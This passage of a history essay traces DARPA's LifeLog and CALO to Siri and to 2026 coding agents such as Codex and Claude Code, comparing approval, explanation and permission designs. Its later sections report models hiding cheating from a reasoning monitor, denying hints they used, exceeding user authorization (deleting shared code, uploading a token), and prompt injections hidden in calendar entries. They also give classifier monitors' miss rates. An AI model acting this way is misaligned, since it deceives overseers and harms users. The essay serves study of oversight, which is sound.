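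Their explanation has some support in what DARPA did next. It kept funding PAL, and by August 2004 it was seeking proposals for another recording project, the Advanced Soldier Sensor Information System and Technology (DARPA's *BAA 04-38 Proposer Information Pamphlet* (2004)). Reason's *LifeLog Goes to War?* relays Shachtman's report that sensors in soldiers' gear would capture what they saw, said and did in combat, and software would turn this into digital memories. DARPA was therefore still interested in assistants and in recording experience, but it had dropped the recording of ordinary life, which people had objected to. However, the new project had the obvious military use that Pike couldn't find in LifeLog, so a change in priorities may be a true description as well as a convenient one.

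The exact date of the cancellation is uncertain. Trench Art puts it in February 2004, and Reason in the spring. WHYY's *Facebook, a computing pioneer, a secret government program, and a strange coincidence* gives February 4, the day Facebook launched. The shared date gave rise to a rumor that Facebook secretly continued LifeLog, but WHYY found no evidence that DARPA or the intelligence services had any role in creating Facebook.

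Congress's action against TIA had mixed results for privacy. Some of the research moved to intelligence agencies, where the public could learn less about it. Two projects to build privacy protections into such tools ended, according to CBS News' *Privacy Safeguards Quietly Killed* (2004). Dempsey had criticized LifeLog but saw an advantage in its public visibility. Companies and universities would do similar work anyway, he said, but people could read about a government project and influence it.

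### Trusting the assistant without trusting its sponsor

LifeLog's design included much of what CALO's users later asked for. Its users would have been able to ask why it had done something, see the data behind a conclusion, correct mistakes and switch it off. Someone could reasonably have trusted the software because of these features but not trusted DARPA, because none of them would limit what a government agency did with a copy of the diary.

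People judge an assistant and the agency behind it on different evidence. Users find out whether an assistant is reliable by working with it. Nobody had used LifeLog, so its critics judged DARPA by its other projects, and in 2003 they had TIA in mind. A better explanation system would not have changed their opinion. Aftergood wanted oversight and Dempsey wanted rights for the people the software described, and both would have had to come largely from outside the software.

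In May 2003, Techdirt's *A Spy Machine Of DARPA's Dreams* observed that people hadn't seemed worried about privacy in Microsoft's MyLifeBits or in a similar project at the consulting firm Accenture, but were suspicious when the Pentagon wanted the same sort of thing. After LifeLog was cancelled, Techdirt's *DARPA Ditches Backup Brain Plans* argued that it had been for the individual's own use and wasn't meant to send data to a government computer.

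Some of the suspicion of LifeLog seems to have been about the sponsor more than the actual risk. A search warrant could reach Bell's archive as well as a LifeLog, yet Dempsey's objection did not become a campaign against Microsoft. But the sponsor may not explain all of the difference in reaction, because the projects weren't identical. Bell was archiving his own life, and he told the Associated Press that DARPA wanted to go further than he had in using artificial intelligence to analyze the data. The evidence of public reaction also comes from columnists, advocacy groups and bloggers, not from a survey.

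It is unclear whether PAL's builders responded to the episode. They had reason to notice it, because Safire had treated PAL and LifeLog as parts of one scheme. DARPA's announcement of the PAL contracts, a month after his column, mentioned requirements for privacy, security and trust. DARPA may have written those requirements before the protests, and there is no evidence that LifeLog prompted them. The later RADAR experiments used an invented conference inbox, so they involved no real "use-ee" of the kind Safire described, but in an ordinary office RADAR would have read messages from people who had never agreed to it.

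## Siri and the other companies that came out of CALO

Siri reached the public less than two years after CALO ended, while LifeLog never got beyond proposals and CALO itself remained a research prototype. SRI spun off Siri Inc., which released an iPhone app in February 2010. Apple bought the company that April and built Siri into the iPhone 4S in October 2011. Siri's founders brought people and ideas from CALO but apparently little of its software, although popular accounts often treat Siri as a phone version of CALO. The founders also left out most of the controls that CALO's researchers had worked on.

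### What passed from CALO to Siri

SRI has described Siri's connection to CALO in different ways. One SRI page credits Siri's technology to CALO and to joint work with EPFL, a Swiss technical university. SRI's *75 Years of Innovation* says only that Siri's development was "influenced by" DARPA's program. Ontolog Forum's *Ontolog Invited Speaker Presentation* (2010), which announced a talk by two of Siri's founders, describes Siri as "born out of" CALO.

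*The development of Siri and the SRI Venture Creation Process*, by Norman Winarsky, Bill Mark and Henry Kressel, is the most detailed account of Siri's origins. Winarsky and Mark were SRI vice presidents who helped start the company, and Kressel worked for an investment firm. The paper traces Siri to two efforts at SRI. The first was Vanguard, a business project that Winarsky and Mark began in 2002 on the premise that people would come to use phones as computers and would need to talk to them. The second was CALO, which began a year later and whose approach to personal assistance the paper calls "a major inspiration".

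Adam Cheyer, CALO's chief architect, had also played a large part in Vanguard. In 2006 he asked to lead a project on a lightweight platform for assistants that use web services. SRI approved the project after a brief presentation and paid for it with its own money. Cheyer's team, which included his doctoral student Didier Guzzoni, built a program called Active, which became Siri's core technology. Cheyer and Guzzoni applied for a patent on Active's approach.

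DARPA did not pay directly for Active, the software at the center of Siri, though Active drew on CALO, Vanguard and SRI's agent research from a decade earlier. Cheyer's idea was older than CALO. According to The Justice's *Developing artificial intelligence* (2012), he had built a prototype almost 20 years earlier, before he had ever seen a web browser.

In Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010), Mark described the idea Siri inherited from CALO's researchers, a model of interaction in which the software knows something about its user and about what it can do in a particular setting. SRI also licensed some inventions to Siri under the Bayh-Dole Act, a US law that allows institutions to own and license what they invent with federal money. But Winarsky told Xconomy that the license covered only a small part of the intellectual property CALO had produced.

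These sources aren't neutral. SRI led CALO and benefits when people credit it with Siri. Winarsky and colleagues were promoting SRI's method of starting companies, so they had a reason to emphasize SRI's own funding. Still, their account of who approved and paid for Active is specific, and Winarsky's remark about the license fits it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Siri Inc. took over PExA's task engine, the PTIME calendar or the ICEE explanation system.

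The other two founders set the project's commercial direction. Dag Kittlaus, who came from the mobile phone industry, joined in 2007 and became chief executive. Tom Gruber, a specialist in representing knowledge for computers, became chief technology officer.

### Booking a hotel room

At a two-day meeting, the team decided that Siri would be a "do engine", which would get things done through web services instead of returning links. They had market research suggesting that 25 percent of smartphone users gave up each time they had to click through another screen. At that rate, only about 32 of every 100 people would get through four screens:

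0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32

A request for approval can also add a screen. Unlike CALO's researchers, the founders could lose sales this way, so they had a commercial reason to ask their users as little as possible.

In Winarsky and colleagues' example, a user asks for a top-rated hotel in San Francisco for the next night, with a pool and a fitness center. Siri was to handle the request in five steps:

1. A commercial speech recognition program turns the user's words into text.
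2. Active works out what the user wants. Its developers had attached processing rules to an ontology, so the program could recognize "San Francisco" as the location of a hotel search and "tomorrow night" as the date.
3. Siri sends these details to websites that take hotel reservations or publish reviews, and combines the results.
4. The user sees a list of suitable hotels.
5. The user confirms one of them, which allows Siri to make the reservation.

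A restaurant booking would presumably have worked the same way. Vator (2009) listed OpenTable, a reservation service, among the sites the unreleased app used.

By confirming a hotel, the user both chooses it and gives permission to book it. This keeps the number of questions low, but the user has only one chance to catch a mistake. The request contains five details: the city, the date, the rating, the pool and the fitness center. If Siri understood each one correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get at least one wrong in about 23 percent of requests:

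1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

A user would probably notice a hotel in the wrong city, but a wrong date is easier to miss unless the screen shows it next to the hotel's name.

Winarsky and colleagues argue that Siri's likely worst case was a request it couldn't answer, which it would pass to a search engine. That is true of questions such as when a film starts, but the worst case for a booking is reserving a room that the user didn't want and can't cancel.

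When Gruber demonstrated Siri by asking to see *Star Trek*, it displayed show times at nearby theaters. According to InternetNews' *iPhone's Next Phase*, Siri could in theory have handled the whole ticket purchase if it had the user's credit card details. CALO's PExA had only simulated purchases, so Siri was closer to making real transactions, although its tasks were much shorter.

### The controls that Siri left out

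| Control question | CALO | Siri as its founders designed it |
|---|---|---|
| What can users delegate? | Office tasks that could last for days | One short request at a time, mainly for travel and entertainment |
| When does it ask? | At points set by its programmers or by the user's advice | When the user has to choose from its results |
| Can users teach it? | Yes, by changing its procedures in plain English | No; developers added new kinds of task |
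| Can users give it standing advice? | Yes, about its methods and its freedom to act | Not in the founders' description |
| Can it explain itself? | Yes, from a record of its reasons and sources | No counterpart to ICEE |
| Does it offer unrequested help? | Yes, including reminders and warnings | Planned, such as offering to find a hotel when a flight is late |

Public explanations from the founders for these omissions are hard to find, but some reasons can be inferred from the product. A hotel search takes seconds, so users don't need to ask why it is delayed. Standing advice is most useful when software makes decisions while its user is doing something else, and Siri mostly acted when someone spoke to it. Its range of tasks was also narrow enough for developers to write them all, without relying on users of a free app to teach it.

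The company instead put its effort into understanding requests, which Winarsky and colleagues call the biggest technical hurdle. They also wanted Siri to respond gracefully to requests outside its range, which Active had not been designed to do.

At least in public, Siri's founders still promised an assistant that would learn. In his June 2009 talk *Siri*, Gruber (2009) described a virtual assistant as something that gets to know its user, acts on the user's behalf and improves with time. But he also told an audience, "This is not AI". CALO's builders had presented their assistant as a large advance in AI, while Siri's founders had been pitching to investors who knew that earlier attempts had failed.

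Siri's business model also created a conflict of interest that CALO didn't have. The company planned to take a percentage of the sales it brought to hotels, airlines and other businesses. Weber's *Secrets of Siri*, an article for the Computer History Museum, explains that a hotel could pay much more for a completed booking than for an advertisement. If two hotels suited a user equally well, Siri would earn more by listing the one with the higher commission first. There is no evidence that it did so, and the app earned only a few thousand dollars around its launch, mainly because people used its free services. But a user would have had good reason to ask why one hotel came first.

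### Trust through speed and personality

Gruber said trust would be a key feature of Siri, because such a system works better when it has more information about its user's life. CALO's users had wanted transparency and sources before they would trust it. Siri's designers focused on making the app quick and pleasant to use.

Siri's developers thought short waiting times were a main cause of user satisfaction. The app was too slow on the iPhone model they had first designed it for, so they redesigned it for a faster one. They also wanted Siri to "surprise and delight" people with what it knew about them. Inside SRI the project had been called HAL, after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the team dropped the name because of its negative connotations, Winarsky told Xconomy.

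A few hundred people tested the app from about November 2009 to February 2010, which helped the company tune the interface. By the end of the first weekend after its release, people had downloaded it 200,000 times. The downloads are good evidence of interest, but people can download a free app without trusting it with anything important.

Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, called Kittlaus in the week after the launch. Winarsky and colleagues recall that Jobs understood Siri would always make some mistakes with language and wasn't discouraged, although Apple designed most of its products "for perfection". Weber writes that Apple then developed only part of the founders' plan for a general "do engine". The 2011 release answered "I love you Siri" with "All you need is love—and your iPhone", and it could make an appointment or dial a number.

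Jokes probably made Siri's failures easier to forgive, but they did not help users judge when it was right. The email-sorting experiments at Oregon State University had found a similar gap between how much users liked software and how well they understood it.

### CALO's other descendants

SRI lists several more companies that grew out of CALO. Tempo AI made a "smart calendar" for the iPhone, Trapit delivered news and other content chosen for each reader, and Desti was a travel guide for the iPad. Social Kinetics used learning to personalize treatment strategies for people with chronic diseases.

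Most of these products carried less risk than an assistant that buys things or writes to people. If a news app chooses a bad article, the reader can skip it and loses little time. Social Kinetics was the exception, because bad advice about treatment could harm a patient.

SRI's list shows that Tempo was related to CALO, but not whether Tempo's calendar used PTIME's software or how much Tempo did without a request.

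Siri founders Cheyer and Kittlaus started Viv Labs with Chris Brigham in 2012 to build on their original plan, and sold it to Samsung in 2016. Weber reports that parts of Viv survive in Samsung's assistant, Bixby, but that Samsung did not adopt the founders' larger plan for an assistant at the center of many connected services.

### The recordings dispute

Siri users also had to trust Apple with what their devices' microphones picked up. In July 2019, the Guardian reported that contractors who checked the quality of Siri's responses regularly heard private material, including medical details, drug deals and couples having sex. Siri had often recorded these by accident, when another sound triggered it instead of its wake phrase. Apple replied that it used less than 1 percent of daily activations for this work and did not link the recordings to users' Apple IDs.

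A small percentage gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose Apple selected 0.5 percent of activations at random, and someone activated Siri ten times a day. The chance that a reviewer would hear at least one of that person's recordings in a 30-day month is

1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78 percent

Apple suspended the reviews in August 2019 and apologized later that month. It said it would stop keeping audio recordings by default, let people choose to share theirs, and allow only Apple employees to listen to them. It said it would still use computer-generated transcripts to improve Siri.

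Users in the United States had meanwhile sued Apple over accidental recordings. In a settlement made public in January 2025, Apple agreed to pay $95 million without admitting wrongdoing. Owners whose devices had accidentally recorded a private conversation could claim up to $20 per device, for up to five devices.

Apple's changes let users decide whether anyone at the company could listen to them. The changes did less for other people in the room, the "use-ees" William Safire had worried about with LifeLog, because a guest whose voice Siri picks up by accident has not agreed to the owner's settings.

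The dispute also concerned whether users could trust Siri to protect their privacy, which had barely come up in the CALO interviews. The users interviewed for CALO mostly worried about wrong answers, but Siri could have sent a private conversation to a contractor even if it had answered every question correctly.

### What Siri may do in 2026

On June 8, 2026, Apple announced a rebuilt version of Siri called Siri AI (Apple, 2026). It came out that September with iOS 27 (Christoffel, 2026, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*). Apple did not initially offer it on iPhones or iPads in the European Union, and did not offer it at all in China while the company worked through regulatory requirements. Apple added more languages on October 26 (Apple, 2026).

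Siri AI can search a user's messages, emails and photos, and answer questions about what is on the screen. It can also act in apps, for example by drafting an email, editing and sharing photos, or saving a recipe in Notes. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, found its underlying models much weaker than those of the leading AI companies, but thought Siri AI had an advantage because it could use personal information and act in the apps already on the phone. CALO's designers had wanted a similar combination of knowledge about the user and access to the user's tools.

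#### Whose models it uses

Siri AI runs on Apple's Foundation Models, which Apple developed "in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models", according to a companion announcement by Apple (2026). Some of these models run on the device, and others run on a server system called Private Cloud Compute. Apple promises that it neither stores nor has access to users' personal data on this system, and that outside experts can check this. Crosley, in *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*, reports that Apple has extended Private Cloud Compute from its own data centers to Google's cloud, under the same core requirements.

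Users of the Siri app can also switch to OpenAI's ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). Apple's promise about Private Cloud Compute applies to the requests that system handles, so users can't tell from that promise alone what happens to a question they send to ChatGPT.

These protections are stronger than a promise about who may listen to recordings, because outsiders can test them. They can keep an email private from Apple, but they don't make Siri's actions more reliable, so Siri could still send that email to the wrong person.

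#### What it must confirm

Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a talk for app developers, explains when Siri asks for permission. Apple assigns each type of action a level of risk according to its side effects. Deleting photos is risky because the user may lose them, and so are actions that could send private data elsewhere or change something that several people share. Before Siri acts, the phone's software combines this fixed information with the current state of the system. If the total risk is high, Siri asks the user and can't carry out the action if the user declines.

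Apple's rule resembles RADAR's requirement that users approve anything other people could notice, and Apple's engineers also single out "externally visible side effects". But Apple's rule also covers deletions, which RADAR's could miss, and, like Horvitz's, it depends partly on how much harm an action could do. These similarities don't show that Apple took the rule from those projects.

Apple's engineers give a different reason for it. They are worried about attackers, while RADAR's designers were mainly worried about honest mistakes. Someone can hide instructions in the emails, calendar entries and web pages that a language model reads along with the user's request. In one of the talk's examples, a user asks an app to organize a tea party, and a calendar entry contains instructions to delete the user's data. An attacker could also change only a detail of the action, so that a message meant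 for the user's mother goes to the attacker.

A confirmation prevents an unwanted deletion if the user reads it, but it prevents a misdirected message only if it shows the recipient clearly and the user checks. Apple's engineers acknowledge that hidden instructions remain an unsolved research problem, so they combine confirmations with other measures, such as marking text from outside sources as untrusted. They prefer fixed rules as a baseline because developers can determine exactly what those rules guarantee. App developers can also require the user to unlock the device before Siri runs an action, according to Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*.

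Users may find it hard to predict when Siri will ask for confirmation. In *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, an Apple engineer tells a developer only that Siri "may" request it for actions such as deletions. Whether Siri asks can depend on the state of the phone, so the same request could prompt a question one day and not the next. This is sensible for security, since a deletion is more suspicious after Siri has read a stranger's email. But it brings back a problem from the Electric Elves, whose users did not know when their agents would act alone.

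In Apple's developer guidance, Apple and app developers hold most of the controls. Users mostly answer yes or no when Siri asks, whereas PExA's users could tell it to get permission before scheduling anything after 5:00.

#### Teaching and unrequested help

Teaching has returned in another part of the iPhone, the Shortcuts app. Users can now describe a routine in ordinary language, such as setting the morning alarm each evening to suit the next day's first appointment. The app assembles the steps, and users can describe any changes they want. CALO's Tailor did something similar for office procedures, though there is no sign that Apple based the feature on it.

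In its two June announcements, Apple mentions neither a way to ask Siri why it did something nor a record like the one ICEE used to answer such questions.

The new software also offers unrequested help. When a user calls an airline, the Phone app can find the booking's confirmation code in the user's email and display it. Apple says this feature uses whom the user is calling, not what they are saying, and runs entirely on the device. Messages can suggest creating a reminder or sending particular photos, but the user has to tap the suggestion.

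A bad suggestion of this kind only distracts people, but they may see many in a day. *If Apple's AI suggestions in Messages annoys you, there's a solution* (Lovejoy, October 2026) predicted that the suggestions in a test version of iOS 27.2 would annoy some users and reported that a remedy was coming.

The Passwords app goes further. Once the user agrees with a single tap, it can visit websites, sign in and replace weak passwords with strong ones. The user knows the goal but doesn't approve each step. One approval can cover changes to several accounts, as it could cover a batch of website updates in RADAR, and a mistake could lock the user out of an account.

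## What later assistants kept and what they dropped

Siri's founders left out most of CALO's controls, but later developers faced the problems those controls were meant to solve. DARPA returned to explanation in 2017, in a program run by David Gunning, who had managed PAL. Approval, limits set in advance and the problem of the silent user came up again with the coding agents of 2025 and 2026. These are language models that edit files and run commands for a programmer, and Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-documented examples. Their developers seem to have worked out most of their rules from scratch, though the rules are often close to what the DARPA teams had built.

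### A second DARPA program on explanation

The Explainable AI program ran from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists 11 teams building explainable software, a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory as evaluator. Gunning had managed PAL and Command Post of the Future during earlier periods at DARPA, according to his biography in the article.

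SRI and Carnegie Mellon, which had led CALO and RADAR, each led a team. So did Oregon State University, whose researchers had run the email-sorting experiments that CALO helped fund. The connection through people and institutions is therefore solid, but the research is much less connected. The article's reference list includes none of the papers on CALO's explanations.

One likely reason is that the technical problem had changed. ICEE, CALO's explanation component, could look up which step the assistant was on and what had triggered it. By 2017 the most accurate systems were deep neural networks, which store what they have learned as numbers, with no list of steps to look up. Some teams modified the networks so that they learned features people could recognize. Others used models with a more readable structure. Still others treated the system as a black box, experimented with its inputs,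 and inferred a simpler model that behaved in roughly the same way.

A simpler stand-in model can give a clear explanation that is wrong about the original model. ICEE's records could be incomplete, but they came from the engine that did the work. Still, Gunning and Aha thought such older systems had been too brittle for the real world, and that summarizing a program's inner workings often failed to give users an explanation they could use.

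The term "Explainable AI" is older than DARPA's program of that name. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) traces it to a US Army system for training commanders. That system's explanations were essentially a record of the task, which was closer to ICEE than most of what DARPA funded under the name.

### When explanations helped

CALO's researchers had asked users what would make them trust the software, but they never compared people who saw explanations with people who didn't. The new program built that comparison into its studies. Each team was to test its system with full, partial and no explanations, along with a standard system that couldn't produce explanations. The standard system matters because a team may give up some accuracy to make its software explainable, and comparing the new system only with itself would hide that loss.

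The teams also aimed for what Gunning and Aha called "appropriate" trust, in which users know when to rely on the system and when not to. This was a better target than trust alone. Researchers could measure users' understanding by asking them to predict what the software would do next.

In one study, people played a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II alone, then with an AI helper, then with the helper after seeing explanations of its behavior. The helper was good at some things and bad at others, so players had a reason to learn which. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports that players began with "impressively wrong" ideas about the helper, and that those who understood it better worked with it better. If everyone went through the stages in that order, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

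About 12,700 people took part in the program's studies, and a researcher guided about 1,900 of them. Matt Turek of DARPA summarized the results in his 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong and in unusual cases, but the effort of reading them could make people perform worse. The finding about AI errors matches a gap in ICEE, whose builders were still working on how to explain failures when CALO ended.

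Turek's slides include an odd result from medical imaging. Radiologists who saw examples of what an algorithm had learned about collapsed lungs were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at diagnosing the patient, so understanding the software did not ensure a correct diagnosis.

Other studies are less encouraging. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews experiments in which explanations based on rules or examples made people rely more on a system's predictions, even incorrect ones. It also notes that findings across the field are often inconsistent. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) had 286 people answer multiple-choice questions with advice from a software agent. Participants saw one of seven kinds of explanation, or none. Those who found the agent more explainable also trusted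 it more, but explanations didn't change how often people followed its advice, even though the researchers had prepared good ones by hand.

I think explanations can help people catch mistakes in difficult work, but a rise in trust is poor evidence that the explanations have helped. Turek also reports that letting users give a self-driving system advice as written rules raised trust significantly more than explanations alone. CALO's interviewees had complained of being ignored, a problem that explanations can do little to fix.

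### Language models explaining themselves

A user can ask a current assistant why it did something and get a fluent answer. ICEE answered such questions by looking up a record, but a language model writes new text. Many models also write out a "chain of thought", a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Researchers call such text faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's explanation is faithful by adding a clue to the prompt. Suppose a model answers a question correctly, then switches to C when a researcher adds a note that a professor prefers C. The note probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes the early experiments of this kind, in which hidden patterns in the prompts systematically swayed models that never mentioned them. Another test cuts the written reasoning short or inserts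 an error. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that reasoning.

Models trained to reason at length have the same problem. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models denied seeing a hint while using it in their answers. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a research survey, models given a correct answer as a hint often invent a derivation for it. They also sometimes correct a mistake internally but leave the faulty step in the written reasoning.

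An office assistant might likewise choose a laptop supplier because it was listed first, then give price as the reason. ICEE could not make up a reason like this.

The problem is worse for some models and tasks than for others. *Lie to Me* mentions a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the study tested only hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree with its user. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews evidence that models depend more on their written steps when a problem needs heavy computation or when developers have trained them to reason. Larger models without that training often don't rely on the steps they write. The paper also describes an experiment in which agents learned, under too much training pressure, to hide their cheating from a model that was reading their reasoning, so developers who penalize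 bad explanations may make them worse.

A more hopeful approach is to test each explanation against behavior. If price is the stated reason for a model's choice of supplier, someone can change the price and run the choice again. *Position* (2026) describes similar tests and suggests using them to train models toward more faithful reasoning. A user could even test a recommendation this way, but the test would be less help with an email that has already been sent.

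Current agents still keep execution records, but for different readers. OpenAI keeps logs of Codex's activity that include the original request, the tools it used, the approvals and the results. When something suspicious happens, an AI system reviews the logs and passes its analysis to the security team. These logs resemble ICEE's execution information, but ICEE showed its records to the person who had delegated the work and also stored the conditions that made each step necessary. Codex's logs can include the fact that it ran a command after a certain message, but they don't record the reason in the same way.

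### Which actions need approval

RADAR's agents could prepare anything without the user's approval, but needed it before doing anything other people could notice. Anthropic uses nearly the same division as an example for its Claude apps, where a user can let Claude read a calendar without asking each time but require approval before it sends an invitation. In the Claude apps, the user chooses the setting for each kind of action, whereas RADAR's designers chose it for everyone.

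Coding agents have other boundaries. Codex normally works in a sandbox, an area that the operating system fences off. The sandbox typically covers the current project and has network access turned off. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also describes a policy on when the agent must stop and ask. Under the "on-request" policy, Codex asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, and OpenAI says users can let a second agent answer most of these requests. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user approves most file edits, commands and network access. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, does the reviewing, according to Anthropic.

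| Agent and setting | What it may do unasked | What needs approval | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Read email, fill in forms, plan work | Actions others could notice | The user |
| Codex, on-request | Work inside the sandbox | Going beyond the sandbox | The user, or a reviewing agent |
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Read files, run read-only commands | Most edits, commands and network access | The user |
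| Claude Code, auto mode | Read files, edit files in the project | Most other actions | A classifier, then the user after repeated blocks |

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, which is only loosely related to how much harm it can do. Inside the sandbox an agent can't email a client, but it may be able to ruin the only copy of a file. Auto mode allows edits within a project because programmers usually keep earlier versions and can review the changes. Its classifier mainly screens for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Ben Shneiderman had argued for reversible actions long before, and the Electric Elves team had left them for future work.

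Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. A quick filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check reconsiders whatever it flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 percent, and the two stages together 0.4 percent. The second stage also let more bad actions through, and the full system missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorized.

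In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the PR's history. PExA's designers had avoided such judgments by making users state their permissions as rules.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions but none of Claude's remarks. Anthropic removed the remarks so that Claude's arguments couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision. CALO's users wanted to hear the software's reasons before trusting it, while this design treats those reasons as a possible source of error, which seems wise given the research on faithfulness. But the design makes provenance harder to check, which CALO's users had also asked to be able to do. Because the classifier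 doesn't receive search results either, it can't determine whether Claude found a job number in a list or made it up.

Anthropic attributes its rules to its own experience with agents that deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token, and tried to alter a live database. Its account doesn't mention RADAR or any other DARPA assistant, so Anthropic probably arrived at similar rules independently. One user also seems to have rediscovered RADAR's rule. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his coding, but goes back to approving each action when the work involves other teams.

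### Approval by habit

RADAR's researchers never measured how often people approved a wrong form. Anthropic tested something close to this in 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

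Testers got worse with practice, catching about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People caught only six that it had missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943:

937 / 1,053 ≈ 89.0 percent

943 / 1,053 ≈ 89.6 percent

In this test, adding a human reviewer to the classifier helped almost not at all, but the test favored the classifier. The commands were obviously dangerous, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. A person's main advantage is knowing what they meant by "clean up the PR", and they can't use that knowledge to judge a planted command. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. I still find the decline within sessions hard to dismiss, since the same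 conditions applied throughout.

Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret, because a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but if only one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9 percent. According to OpenAI, Codex's reviewing agent approves around 99 percent of the requests it reviews, and boredom is not a plausible explanation for that rate.

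Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own settings, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Users' settings are clearer evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By mid-2026, 62 percent had bypassed permissions altogether or told Claude Code to stop asking about some kind of shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, experienced users shifted toward automatic approval but also interrupted the agent more often. They still supervised it, but by watching for trouble rather than approving steps.

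People read some requests much more carefully than others. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject 39 percent of them. Users know whether a plan is what they want, but to approve a single command they have to judge whether it is safe, often in the middle of other work. ICEE could also describe a task's steps before a user delegated it, which now looks like one of CALO's better ideas. The 39 percent doesn't show that users spot dangerous plans, because they may have preferred a different approach.

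*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes the agent in the code editor Cursor and concludes that too many prompts are themselves a safety problem, because people stop reading them. Cursor therefore also gives part of the reviewing to an automatic reviewer. Three developers have now kept RADAR's checkpoint but replaced the person there with an automatic reviewer.

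### Limits set in advance

PExA's users could advise it on how to do a task and when to ask permission. Claude Code's users can do both, but in separate places. They write guidance about methods in ordinary language in a file called CLAUDE.md, and they set permissions in a list of rules that allow an action, forbid it, or require Claude Code to ask first.

Claude Code enforces permission rules whatever the model decides, while the CLAUDE.md file only influences what the model tries to do, as Anthropic warns its users. Someone who writes "Never push code without asking" in CLAUDE.md is therefore making a request, and needs a permission rule to enforce it. One proposal for CALO's agent treated all advice as soft, so a desirable enough goal could outweigh it. Claude Code is closer to the Electric Elves, whose users could also set firm prohibitions.

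When rules conflict, a prohibition overrides a requirement to ask, which overrides a permission. This holds even when the permission is more specific, so a user who forbids all commands to a cloud service can't make an exception for one harmless command. Prohibitions also took precedence in the Elves. I know of no evidence that Anthropic took the idea from them, and it is an obvious choice for anyone who worries more about harm than inconvenience.

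DARPA had wanted users to give advice in natural dialogue, without programming. The enforceable rules in Claude Code are a step back from this, because users write them as patterns that the program compares with the text of a command. A rule against commands beginning "git push", which sends code to a shared server, doesn't stop the same command with an option between the two words. Anthropic says such rules are not a security boundary. PExA's rule about meetings after 5:00 had a similar gap, but pattern rules have many more gaps, and few users could list them.

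Claude Code can turn users' everyday answers into standing rules, which PExA could not do. Someone who approves a test command can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", and the program saves a rule. Users therefore don't have to imagine every situation beforehand. But the standard prompt can only loosen the limits. It has no "No, and never ask again" option, so a user who wants a firm prohibition has to write one.

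Permissions therefore tend to pile up. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands, and most of these rules were so broad that they effectively allowed any command. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it runs, so risky commands still reach the classifier. This makes the software stricter than its user asked it to be, which would probably have surprised PExA's designers, who trusted the user's judgment.

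### When nobody answers

The Elves' agents waited five minutes for an answer and then decided for themselves, which led to some of their worst mistakes. Claude Code generally treats silence as a refusal. When it runs unattended in its standard setting, it denies any action that needs approval unless the user has approved it in advance. It also denies an action if the automatic reviewer fails to give a verdict.

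In auto mode, Claude usually looks for another way to do the job when an action is refused. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user. If nobody is there, the run ends.

The Elves would ask, wait, and then act if no one answered. Claude Code has dropped that last step for anything its rules hold back. This is workable because leaving code unfinished overnight does little harm, whereas the Elves' inaction would have left colleagues waiting in a meeting room. A coding agent that stopped halfway through changing a live database would face the Elves' problem again, because a flat refusal might leave the data in a worse state than either finishing or never starting.

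Auto mode also reduces the number of questions by encouraging Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification. Claude then settles small ambiguities itself, and the user may learn of them only from the result. The rules include nothing like the Elves' calculation of how likely a reply is and how much harm waiting would do.

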